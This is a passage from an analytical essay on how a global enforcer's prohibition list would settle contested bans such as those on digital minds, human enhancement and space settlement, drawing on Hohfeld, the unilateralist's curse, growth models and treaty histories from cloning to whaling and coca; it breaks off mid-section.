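This objection applies to the prohibition list. In the example with three groups, two of the three wanted each ban, yet the rule produced an empty list. Leaving a ban off settles the dispute in favor of whoever wants to do the act, even though it looks like abstaining.

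Tullock replied the same year in his *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975). He noted that when transactions do not affect outsiders, markets are Pareto optimal, which means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. He thought that most market transactions have only trivial effects on outsiders. He also noted that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money within the middle class, and relatively little goes from the wealthy to the poor. If so, majority rule may do less for the sick child than Rae's example suggests. But these remarks do not help much with contested bans, where the two sides disagree about whether the effects on others are trivial. For example, someone who thinks a data center is full of suffering minds will not accept that its owner's business affects nobody else.

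A more recent defense, *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg, 2021), concedes more to Rae. It illustrates the problem with five voters and a two-thirds rule. A change fails whether three voters want it or only two do, so the people who like the existing arrangement have extra power. Munger and Vanberg call this a serious challenge, but they ask critics for a standard of legitimacy that does not depend on agreement. Without one, a critic has only his own opinion that the existing arrangement is bad.

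That is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants to force a contested ban on the rest of the world. But people who defend permission as the default must also justify it, and they cannot appeal to agreement if the default is itself in dispute. The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Andrew Lister disagree about whether a neutral order should fall back on permission.

Voting rules can also fall between a simple majority and unanimity. The International Whaling Commission, for example, can amend its main regulations with three-quarters of the votes cast. Cebula and Kafoglis look for the threshold at which the benefits of wider agreement most exceed the harm from blocked decisions. They treat Rae's preference for simple majority as a special case, in which raising the threshold always does more harm than good. But governments often look for consensus even where a treaty does not require it. Hovi and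 Sprinz report that, in a database of environmental agreements, unanimity and consensus made up 79% of the decision rules used in practice, compared with 47% of those written into the treaties.

### From an omission to a protected freedom

Leaving a ban off the list means that people may do the act, but it does not by itself mean that others must let them. The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld explained this difference in work collected in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919). A person has a liberty (Hohfeld usually called it a "privilege") to do something if he has no duty to refrain from it. He has a claim-right if someone else has a duty toward him.

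In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to stay out of his way. If he eats it, he has wronged nobody. If one of the owners holds the dish so tightly that he cannot get at the salad, that owner has not wronged him either. The man has a liberty to eat the salad but no claim-right against interference.

Suppose one country creates digital minds and its neighbor considers this monstrous. If the list doesn't ban creating them, the first country has a liberty to do so. If the list didn't ban force across borders either, the neighbor would have a liberty to bomb the data centers, as far as the enforcer was concerned. But the proposed lists do ban such attacks, so the neighbor has a duty not to attack. The first country has a matching claim-right, backed by an authority powerful enough to stop any army. Banning force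 across borders but not the creation of digital minds therefore protects the disputed act.

The United Nations Charter already forbids most attacks by one state on another, but nobody can reliably enforce it. If a global enforcer upheld that rule but left a contested practice alone, people with restrictive values would not get the ban they wanted and would lose any realistic prospect of stopping the practice by force. Their loss would grow over time if the communities that allow the practice outgrew the others.

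The protection is limited, because the neighbor could still refuse to trade, offer money, broadcast its objections or give asylum to digital minds that escaped. How much of this remained possible would depend on the rest of the list, since Neyman's rule against extortion, read broadly, might cover the threat of a trade embargo. The ban on force also protects restrictive communities, since nobody could invade them to make them accept digital minds or enhancement at home. That may matter a great deal to people who only want to live by their own rules.

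Hohfeld warned against assuming that a liberty automatically includes protection. He criticized an English judge, Lord Lindley, for reasoning that because a man was at liberty to deal with whomever he liked, everyone else had a duty not to prevent it. Hohfeld wrote that whether to add such a duty is "ultimately a question of justice and policy". Supporters of a short list therefore have to defend the ban on force separately, rather than derive it from the decision to leave other bans off.

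### Would everyone accept the ban on force?

A ban on force across borders meets the list's standard only if every value system with a say accepts it. Nearly everyone would accept a ban on wars of plunder. Fewer would accept a ban with no exceptions, because many people think an outside power may, or even must, use force to stop a massacre if nothing else will work. Someone who believes digital minds can suffer as people do could make the same argument for using force against a country that tortures millions of them. Neyman's possible exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan suggests governments would ask for exceptions for less noble reasons too.

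Treating the exceptions strictly can leave the permissive side unprotected from attack. Suppose one value system accepts a ban on all force across borders, another accepts it except for force to stop the torture of digital minds, and a third accepts it except for force to stop heritable enhancement. All three agree to forbid only force that falls under neither exception. A list of only uncontested bans would then allow countries to torture digital minds, and would also allow their neighbors to go to war to stop them. The enforcer would have to allow some of the wars it was meant to prevent.

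Supporters of the list could reply that everyone would eventually accept a ban on force without exceptions, because each side has more to fear from other people's crusades than to gain from its own. This is plausible, especially if the weapons are very destructive. The ban on force would then be part of a bargain, in which some parties accept a rule they would reject on its own. But parties that can bargain over the ban on force can also bargain over other bans. The restrictive side could offer to give up its right to intervene in exchange for a ban on the practice it most wants to stop.

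## Does the permissive side's advantage grow over time?

A restrictive government that hopes to trade its right to intervene for a ban has reason to do so early, because its bargaining position may get worse. Once the enforcer tolerates a disputed act, somebody will probably do it, and some of the results may be permanent. Communities that allow the act may grow faster than those that don't, and people who exist because of it may get a say in whether to ban it.

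### One actor is enough

An act is prevented only if everyone able to do it refrains. Suppose 20 countries could create digital minds, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead. If each country has a 5% chance every decade, the chance that at least one goes ahead within 50 years is over 99%.

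Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe this problem among people who all want what is best for everyone. Each of them estimates how much good an initiative would do, and some estimates are too high. If anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the highest estimate, so harmful initiatives go ahead too often even when nobody is biased. In one example, 20 nations could each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, one decides that it would do more good than harm, and the temperature drops for all 20. In a real case, a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two wild rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

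*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the idea to campaigns on behalf of AI systems. In its example, ten organizations each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a campaign would help digital minds. If the campaign would in fact do harm, the chance that none of them launches it is only about 35%. But strictly speaking, according to the essay, the curse requires shared goals. A transhumanist who enhances children against the Vatican's wishes is acting on different goals, not misjudging how to achieve shared ones.

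As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could each act alone should first compare their reasons, or hold a majority vote and respect the result. A vote helps when everyone has the same goal, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but when goals differ it mostly shows which value system has more supporters.

The arithmetic therefore applies to contested bans, but it doesn't show that whoever goes ahead is making a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues concede that even among people with shared goals, mavericks may have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

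The 64% figure also depends on the countries deciding independently. If all 20 governments followed the same scientific advice, they would tend to go ahead or refrain together, and in the extreme case the chance would fall back to 5%. A single actor may also have little effect. For example, a small country that enhanced a few hundred children would change the world very little, at least at first.

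### Growth

Suppose that communities with permissive values start with 1% of the world's resources and grow by 3% a year, while communities with restrictive values start with 99% and grow by 1% a year. The permissive communities catch up after *t* years, where

0.01 × 1.03<sup>*t*</sup> = 0.99 × 1.01<sup>*t*</sup>

so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.01), or about 234 years. After another 234 years, they have 99%.

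| Permissive growth per year | Restrictive growth per year | Years for the permissive side to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% | about 4,700 |
| 3% | 2% | 471 |
| 3% | 1% | 234 |
| 30% | 3% | 20 |

The last row uses figures from Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and the report examines whether AI could raise this to 30%. If the permissive side alone reached 30%, it would overtake the other side within a generation.

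The permissive side might grow faster because it could copy digital workers, enhance human ones and mine other planets. But permitting these things doesn't necessarily make people eager to grow. A society might allow enhancement but spend its wealth on leisure. Some strict religious communities today also have much higher birth rates than their secular neighbors. And a community that rejects only digital minds could still use AI systems that have no experiences, if it could reliably identify them.

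Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a larger economy could outgrow a smaller one that uses exactly the same technology. If every economy grows at the same constant rate, their shares of the total never change. But once AI can do all the work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, and its growth might keep getting faster as it gets larger. In the example above, this would help the *restrictive* communities, which start with 99%, as long as their own rules let them use the technology.

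Forethought's main reason for doubting that one country could outgrow the rest is that the others could copy its inventions. Preventing this copying would take a large, well-coordinated effort. Copying is less useful to a community that has banned the invention at home, though that community could still buy some goods that others make with it.

Growth can't continue at a constant percentage forever. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that exponential colonization is impossible because every colonist takes up space. Even a civilization that spread in all directions at nearly the speed of light would fill a volume that grows only with the cube of time. After a thousand years, that volume would be growing by about 0.3% a year.

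These limits may come too late to prevent the overtaking. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, according to Forethought, and growing a billionfold at 3% a year takes about 700 years. If everyone stayed on Earth, the leader would eventually run out of new technology and the rest could catch up, but if the leader took most of the solar system before that happened, its lead would become permanent.

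### Selection among settlers

Competition in space could also change which values are common. The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of settlers who fly from star to star, build up resources at each one and launch more ships. Whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. If settlers have varied values and nobody coordinates them, the frontier eventually consists of those who keep up the highest average speed. Life there is harsh, since on average only one of the many ships launched from each star survives to found a new colony.

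This process selects for speed rather than permissiveness. Settlers who stopped to enjoy their new planets would fall behind, however liberal they were. But it clearly disadvantages people who refuse to leave Earth and settlers who refuse a technology that would make their ships faster.

Hanson's result depends on a long chain of generations, and *Space races* points out that the chain might be short. If ships fly directly from home to distant galaxies instead of making many small hops, selection has few generations to act on. Settlers who care about something other than speed could also travel as fast as the rest at first, then turn to their other goals once the frontier had moved on.

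The model also assumes that nobody enforces property rights over unsettled stars. Hanson thought these rights would be very hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, but an enforcer that controlled the launch sites could enforce them before the ships left. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the kind of settlers who prevail depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A global enforcer would be a very strong form of coordination, so leaving expansion off its prohibition list would be a choice to let this selection happen.

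### What nobody can undo

The enforcer can lift a ban at any time, but a ban added late may not achieve what it would have achieved early. If one country creates a million digital minds and the rest of the world then agrees that this was wrong, a new ban can stop the country from making more but can't undo the creation of the first million. Deleting them could be mass killing, especially to people who wanted the ban because they thought such minds could suffer.

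Heritable enhancement might be easier to reverse, since future doctors could perhaps edit the genes back, but the people carrying those genes would have to agree or be forced. Recalling settlers could be harder still. If a ship leaves at 99% of the speed of light and the enforcer changes its mind ten years later, a radio message would take 990 years to catch up. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is more severe for irreversible acts, though even reversible ones can do damage before anyone notices and waste resources on repairing it.

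Waiting also causes irreversible losses. A patient who dies before an enhancement becomes available gains nothing when the ban ends. On Bostrom's figures, even a very long delay to space expansion would lose only a small share of its value. Irreversibility therefore gives the restrictive side a better argument for delaying the settlement of other galaxies than for delaying a treatment that people alive today would want.

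### Who could add a ban later?

The restrictive side might accept a short list in the hope of adding to it once more people agree. If additions need unanimity, they are unlikely, and they become less likely as more groups gain a vote. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one pessimist can block an initiative just as one optimist can launch it. Suppose each of 20 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a new ban. The chance that all of them accept it is about 36%, and it falls to about 13% if 20 more members with the same attitudes join.

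New communities of enhanced people, digital minds or settlers on other planets would probably be harder to persuade, because they would be voting on the practice that produced them and might see a ban as a judgment that they should not exist. Some might still support one. Digital minds that had suffered badly, for example, could be the strongest supporters of a ban on making more.

Digital minds would have a veto only if they had a vote, which existing members could refuse them. Bostrom and colleagues note that the Soviet Union often used its Security Council veto to keep out new members in the early years of the United Nations. A restrictive government with a veto over admission could likewise keep out a republic of digital minds. But the enforcer would then be using force on a growing population that had no say in its rules, which weakens the case that everyone accepts the list. Excluding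 digital minds might not work either, since the countries where they lived could vote on their behalf.

A related problem arises if members vote by population. In a note for Forethought on AGI and world government, MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a country could take power by copying digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot caregivers. They would therefore give each country in the governing coalition a fixed voting weight, based partly on its size. They admit that initially fair weights could become very disproportionate as populations changed. They also want the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the satellite organization Intelsat did.

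Fixed voting weights would help the restrictive side if a majority or supermajority could amend the list. They make no difference under unanimity, because even the member with the smallest vote can block a change. They also don't control how a country votes. After a century of copying, most of a country's citizens might be digital minds, who would inherit the weight that the treaty gave to their human predecessors. Renegotiating the weights would also let growth affect voting power again, since a community that had gone from 1% of the world's resources to half of them would be unlikely to accept 1% of the votes.

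### How long early choices could last

Early advantages can fade as empires fall and religions change, but MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let them persist. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Advanced AI might remove all three obstacles. A government, or several by treaty, could train an AI to uphold a constitution, give the AI the means to enforce it, and store copies of the AI in many places. They could restart the original copy from time to time to check whether newer versions had drifted from their purpose.

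A narrow enforcer is an institution of this kind, so the exact wording of its list and its amendment rule could last a very long time. MacAskill also thinks that leaders who are secure for ten years might use the time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He applies the same reasoning to a world that at first commits only to "some minimal moral norms", which could gradually lead to wider control. If so, a short list might grow, and the restrictive side could benefit, depending on who controlled the enforcer by then.

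MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in how good the future might be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or a takeover by AI. He doesn't claim that any of this is certain, or that permissive values in particular would win. A religious community could use the same technology to pass on its faith unchanged, by designing children who would never doubt it or by altering its adult members' brains.

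But some restrictive communities would refuse to use these tools. Designing children's beliefs is a form of enhancement, and digital copies of the founders would be digital minds if they had experiences. A community that bans enhancement and digital minds would have to rely on upbringing and persuasion, as communities do now, while its rivals might be able to make their values permanent. This could become a larger disadvantage than slow growth.

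### What restrictive communities would keep

A community can get richer while its share of the world's resources falls. In the example with growth rates of 3% and 1%, the restrictive communities' share falls from 99% to 50% in 234 years, but their resources increase tenfold. A community that only wants to farm, worship and raise children by its own rules may lose almost nothing when strangers settle another galaxy. Even Hanson's model allows for isolated places like the Earth, surrounded by large quiet regions with vast unused resources.

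Such a community still needs protection from much larger neighbors, which the enforcer's ban on force across borders would provide. If the enforcer failed, a small community might still survive, provided defense was easier than attack. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an argument that invading another galaxy would be very inefficient. The invaders could not count on finding anything at their destination to slow them down, so they would have to carry fuel for braking and use more energy at the start to accelerate that fuel. This argument applies less to destruction than to conquest, since a projectile doesn't have to slow down before it hits. It also concerns the distances between galaxies. Within the solar system, Deudney's worry that settlers could steer asteroids toward the Earth suggests that attack may be easier than defense.

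Strong defenses would also protect whatever the permissive side had already taken. MacAskill points out that if settlers can easily hold a star system, the first distribution of star systems could last indefinitely, apart from trades and gifts. Under a rule of "finders keepers", whoever was most powerful when settlement began would keep that power. Settlement could happen early and fast. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A Forethought podcast discusses why SpaceX could soon give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity. So unless the parties divide space in advance, who gets it may depend more on who owns the rockets than on anyone's moral views.

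People who want to ban digital minds everywhere lose much more when others expand, even if their own towns are safe and prosperous. They consider a galaxy full of digital minds a far greater wrong than a data center full of them. Their loss grows with the number of digital minds, and it could keep growing long after the permissive side has stopped gaining votes or territory at their expense.

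## What happened when treaties left out contested bans, and when they imposed them?

Nobody has tried a global prohibition list, so the nearest evidence comes from treaties. Governments have often argued over whether to forbid something everywhere. Sometimes opponents kept the ban out of the treaty, and sometimes the treaty included it despite their objections.

| Proposed ban | Who wanted it | Who refused | Decision rule | Result |
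|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human cloning (2001–2005) | Costa Rica, United States and others | Britain, China, Belgium and others | Majority vote, though most hoped for consensus | Non-binding declaration |
| Nuclear weapons, as a war crime (1998) | India, Arab states and others | Most nuclear powers | Package deal, then a vote | Left off the list |
| Autonomous weapons (2026) | Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | United States, Russia | Consensus | More talks, legal form undecided |
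| Owning resources in space (1979 onward) | Many developing countries | United States and other space powers | Binds only those who ratify | Few ratified |
| Commercial whaling (1982) | 25 members of the whaling commission | Japan, Norway, Soviet Union and others | Three-quarters vote, with a right to object | Imposed |
| Chewing coca (1961) | United States and others | Andean users, later Bolivia | Ratification, with amendments easy to block | Imposed |

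### Human cloning

In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to draft a treaty against reproductive cloning, in which doctors implant a cloned embryo in a woman so that she gives birth to a clone. Governments disagreed about research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and harvest its stem cells. Supporters hoped these cells would provide compatible tissue for transplants. But Langlois points out in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017) that for people who believe human life begins at fertilization, therapeutic cloning is reproductive too.

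By 2003 there were two rival proposals for a UN treaty on cloning. The wider one sought to ban all human cloning. The UN's chronology, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, lists 45 sponsors for it, including Costa Rica, the United States, Spain, Italy and many African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. Another 14 countries, including Belgium, Britain, China and Japan, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country decide about cloning for research.

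Supporters and opponents of research cloning each rejected the treaty the other side wanted. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*, the British representative said his country would never join a convention aimed at a global ban on research cloning. According to The Scientist's *UN delays cloning vote*, the American adviser Susan Moore said in 2004 that a partial ban was "unacceptable" because research cloning turned early human life into a commodity. Langlois adds that some states feared that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning.

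In November 2003, Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the cloning debate for two years. The General Assembly's legal committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, and the full Assembly later cut the delay to one year. According to *Variations and voids*, a review of cloning laws, every country wanted to ban reproductive cloning at the time.

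The Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a declaration that asked governments to outlaw every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 members supported it. Judging by the speeches summarized by the United Nations (2005), the vote had little to do with reproductive cloning. China, India, France and Britain all opposed reproductive cloning but voted no. Singapore's representative complained that the original initiative had been "hijacked". Norway opposed research cloning as well, but voted no because the text did not have consensus. South Africa abstained and said that therapeutic cloning was meant to protect human life and was therefore consistent with the declaration.

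All the governments accepted a ban on reproductive cloning, but they failed to adopt one because supporters of a wider ban thought that leaving research cloning out of a cloning treaty would look like approval. Similarly, a government that considers creating digital minds an atrocity might refuse to sign a prohibition list that bans torturing them, because it believes the rule would make creating them respectable.

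After the vote, most governments did what they had already planned. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands said the declaration did not bind them or would not change their policies. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, took up the question again in 2008. Langlois describes how its working group recommended a treaty that year, decided in 2009 that dialogue would be enough, and recommended a treaty again in 2010, before the matter was dropped in 2011. The outgoing chair of UNESCO's bioethics committee thought consensus would always be impossible because the underlying dispute was about the status of the early embryo. By 2015 more governments agreed that a ban on reproductive cloning was needed, but Langlois found no practical progress.

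The restrictive side lost on research cloning even in the United States, which had campaigned for the total ban but never passed a federal law against either research or reproductive cloning. In 2013, scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. The loss was still smaller than it might have been, since many countries passed their own bans and nobody is known to have cloned a child. Since 2006, scientists have also been able to make similar stem cells from ordinary body cells, without an embryo, which has removed much of the reason for research cloning. That change didn't come from a treaty, and nobody in the 2001 talks could have counted on it.

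### Nuclear weapons and the list of war crimes

The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The statute's list of war crimes includes the use of certain weapons, so the negotiators had to decide which weapons to list.

According to Burroughs (1999), in *The Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice*, the leading draft of the statute named poison, gas, expanding bullets, and chemical and biological weapons. Most states also wanted to cover nuclear weapons, either by name or through a general clause on weapons that cause indiscriminate harm or unnecessary suffering. The nuclear powers refused to accept a statute that named nuclear weapons. The roughly 60 "like-minded" states driving the negotiations wanted the nuclear powers to join the court or at least tolerate it.

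In the last days of the conference, without public debate, the negotiators also dropped the explicit mention of chemical and biological weapons. Some Arab states had reportedly asked for this because they resented a list that named those weapons but left out nuclear ones. As with cloning, the treaty lost a less contested ban because of a fight over a more contested one. Burroughs thinks the damage was limited because the treaty kept its ban on poison gas, which covers chemical weapons and possibly biological ones.

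India proposed an amendment that would have added nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to the list. Norway moved that the conference not consider it, and the motion passed by 114 votes to 16, with 20 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Statute of Court Adopted by Non-Recorded Vote of 120 in Favour* (1998). Most states had wanted to cover nuclear weapons, so many delegations apparently gave up a ban they supported in order to save the court. The committee's chairman had described the draft as "a very delicate balance". The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. India's delegate said the message was that the international community had decided "the use of nuclear weapons is not a crime".

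India was an unlikely advocate for this cause, having tested nuclear weapons only two months earlier. Bais (2016), in *India and the International Criminal Court*, finds other, equally important motives. India did not want foreign judges examining how it fought insurgents at home. It objected to the powers of the Security Council, where it has no permanent seat, and it wanted terrorism on the list. When members of India's parliament later asked why the country had stayed out, successive governments cited the primacy of Indian courts, terrorism and the Security Council, but not nuclear weapons.

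India's reading of the omission is also disputable. Burroughs argues that using a nuclear weapon would usually break other rules in the statute, such as the ban on intentionally attacking civilians, which applies to all weapons. When France ratified the statute, it declared that the war crimes article concerned only conventional weapons, but New Zealand declared that nobody could limit the article in that way, and no court has had to decide between the two positions.

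The conference took more care over the death penalty. Some governments wanted the court to be able to impose it and others were firmly opposed, so the negotiators left it out. The conference president then read a declaration that the omission would not legally affect the death penalty in national law. Trinidad and Tobago still refused to sign the statute because of the omission. A prohibition list could carry a similar declaration that leaving a ban off implies no approval of the act. That might have helped in the cloning talks, where implied approval was part of the problem, but it would not satisfy people whose main objection is that the act will continue.

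In December 2017, members of the court expanded the list by making it a war crime to use biological weapons, blinding lasers or weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, as reported in Journalists For Justice's *Biological weapons, undetectable X-ray fragments and laser weapons join the list* (2018). The list still did not explicitly cover nuclear weapons in 2022, according to a statement published by the Coalition for the ICC.

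The ban's supporters meanwhile wrote their own treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the ban has so far bound only countries that had none to give up. The treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining countries to ratify it, as reported in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). According to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), the members agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for this help. The treaty's supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable, but it may be too early to tell whether it will.

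### Autonomous weapons and the AI red lines

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war covered these weapons.

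Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed through the final night. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. It then became a protocol again, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning, the majority offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three the conference had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. It has yet to decide whether the instrument will be binding, and Russia or the United States can veto that decision.

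This closely matches what Underdal's law of the least ambitious program predicts. The majority conceded repeatedly and the two holdouts hardly at all, because without an agreement they could carry on as before. The Swiss government, which presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". But armies are already using AI to find and attack targets, and the longer they rely on it, the more they would have to give up under a ban.

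Consensus had worked better in the same forum in 1995, when the members banned lasers designed to blind people. No army yet depended on such lasers, so the members gave up little by banning them. If that is why the ban succeeded, a ban on creating digital minds would have its best chance before any major company or government depends on them.

Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons will have to pursue rules elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this before, leaving the same convention's talks and concluding their own treaties in 1997 and 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties led many members to destroy their stockpiles, but the largest military powers remained free to use the weapons.

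The outcome also affects the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a much broader campaign that more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for, with strong enforcement. The call contains no list of bans, which made it easier for people with different worries to sign. Its organizers gave examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, AI that passes itself off as human, and systems that copy themselves without permission.

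The examples are mostly acts that few people would defend in public. They do not include creating digital minds, enhancing humans, settling space or developing superintelligence, though a separate public statement called for a stop to superintelligence development a month later. The campaigners thus did roughly what the designers of a short prohibition list would do, and left the most divisive questions for later.

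Even so, they had trouble with governments almost at once. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The governments at the November conference have now given themselves until 2028 to produce a text on autonomous weapons, which may not be binding. A binding global agreement on the whole set by the end of December 2026 looks unachievable, partly because the examples are more contested than they seem. Nearly everyone is against "killer robots", but the United States and Russia do not accept that this settles which weapons they may build.

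### Owning resources in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use, or occupation. It also gives all states the freedom to explore and use space. The drafters did not address whether a company owns the lunar ice or asteroid metal it digs up.

Many developing countries wanted to settle the rules for space mining before anyone could start. The Moon Agreement of 1979 made the Moon and its resources the "common heritage of mankind". It barred anyone from owning resources still in the ground and committed its members to set up an international system for managing those resources once mining was about to become feasible. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build colonies in space, campaigned against the agreement, and the United States never signed it. Fewer than 20 countries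 belong to it today, none of them a leading space power.

With no binding international rule on space resources, the US Congress passed a law in 2015 that lets American citizens own and sell the resources they obtain in space, while disclaiming sovereignty over the places they come from. Supporters usually compare this to fishing, since nobody owns the high seas but a crew owns its catch. Critics reply that mining uses up the place itself, and that a right to sell pieces of the Moon amounts to appropriating it bit by bit. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan soon passed their own laws. In 2020, eight countries signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, and dozens have since joined them. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation.

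The permissive side gained more from the Accords than the omission of a ban. The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around operations in space, where signatories should avoid harmful interference with one another. These zones are supposed to be temporary and to respect free access. But a zone around the only good ice deposit in a crater would come close to giving the first arrival a right to the ice. In Hohfeld's terms, a liberty to mine would be turning into a claim that others stay away.

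The change has done the losing side little harm so far, because nobody yet mines space on a commercial scale. A UN working group is still trying to draft common principles on space resources by consensus. Its members are in a harder position than negotiators were in 1979, because some governments' laws already promise ownership to their companies. Saudi Arabia, one of the few members of the Moon Agreement, signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and announced its withdrawal from the older agreement soon afterward.

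### Whaling

When governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946, their stated aim was to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. By the 1970s many members wanted to end the industry. Some feared that whales would become extinct, and others thought that killing such intelligent animals was wrong however many there were. In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes, three-quarters of those cast. Japan, Norway, Iceland, the Soviet Union, Brazil, Peru and South Korea voted against.

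The losers had several ways around the ban:

- **Objection.** A member that objects within a set period is exempt from a new rule. Norway objected and has hunted commercially since 1993.
- **Research permits.** Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to fishing grounds off Alaska. It then killed whales under a clause allowing members to catch them for science, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic program did not qualify as scientific research under that clause. Japan designed a new program and went back the following year.
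- **Leaving and returning.** Iceland had not objected in time. It left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the ban, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

The commission also sets separate quotas for Indigenous and other communities that hunt whales for subsistence, such as those in Alaska and Greenland. Some opponents of the ban asked why eating whale was a tradition worth protecting in Greenland but not in a Japanese fishing town.

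The ban was supposed to be provisional, and its text committed the commission to reassess it by 1990 and consider new catch limits. It is still in force because lifting it also takes three-quarters of the votes. In 2006 the commission's members voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but the declaration did not lift the ban. By then both sides had spent years recruiting new members, including some with no whaling industry and some with no coast.

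After the International Whaling Commission rejected another Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling in 2018, Japan announced it would leave. It resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, but only in its own waters, and gave up the Antarctic hunt that had caused the most anger abroad. Japan had been the ban's most determined opponent, yet its departure ended a hunt that the ban's supporters had wanted to stop for decades.

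The whaling ban has done well, judged by the number of whales killed. Commercial whaling is now a small industry in a few countries. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway, because demand for whale meat and oil was already falling, and humpback whales recovered in large part because of protections from the 1960s. The ban changed what people did far more than what the dissenting governments believed, and Japan and Norway still don't accept that the killing was wrong.

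### Coca

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves, the raw material for cocaine, for thousands of years, as a mild stimulant and in religious ceremonies. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 put the leaf in the same schedule as cocaine and heroin, and required countries to end coca chewing within 25 years of the treaty taking effect. It made an exception for leaf used to produce a cocaine-free flavoring, which benefited the Coca-Cola Company, but no permanent exception for chewing.

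Bolivia joined the convention in 1976, under a military dictatorship. The Indigenous communities that chewed coca had no real say in the decision, so their own government imposed the ban on them, and they continued to chew coca.

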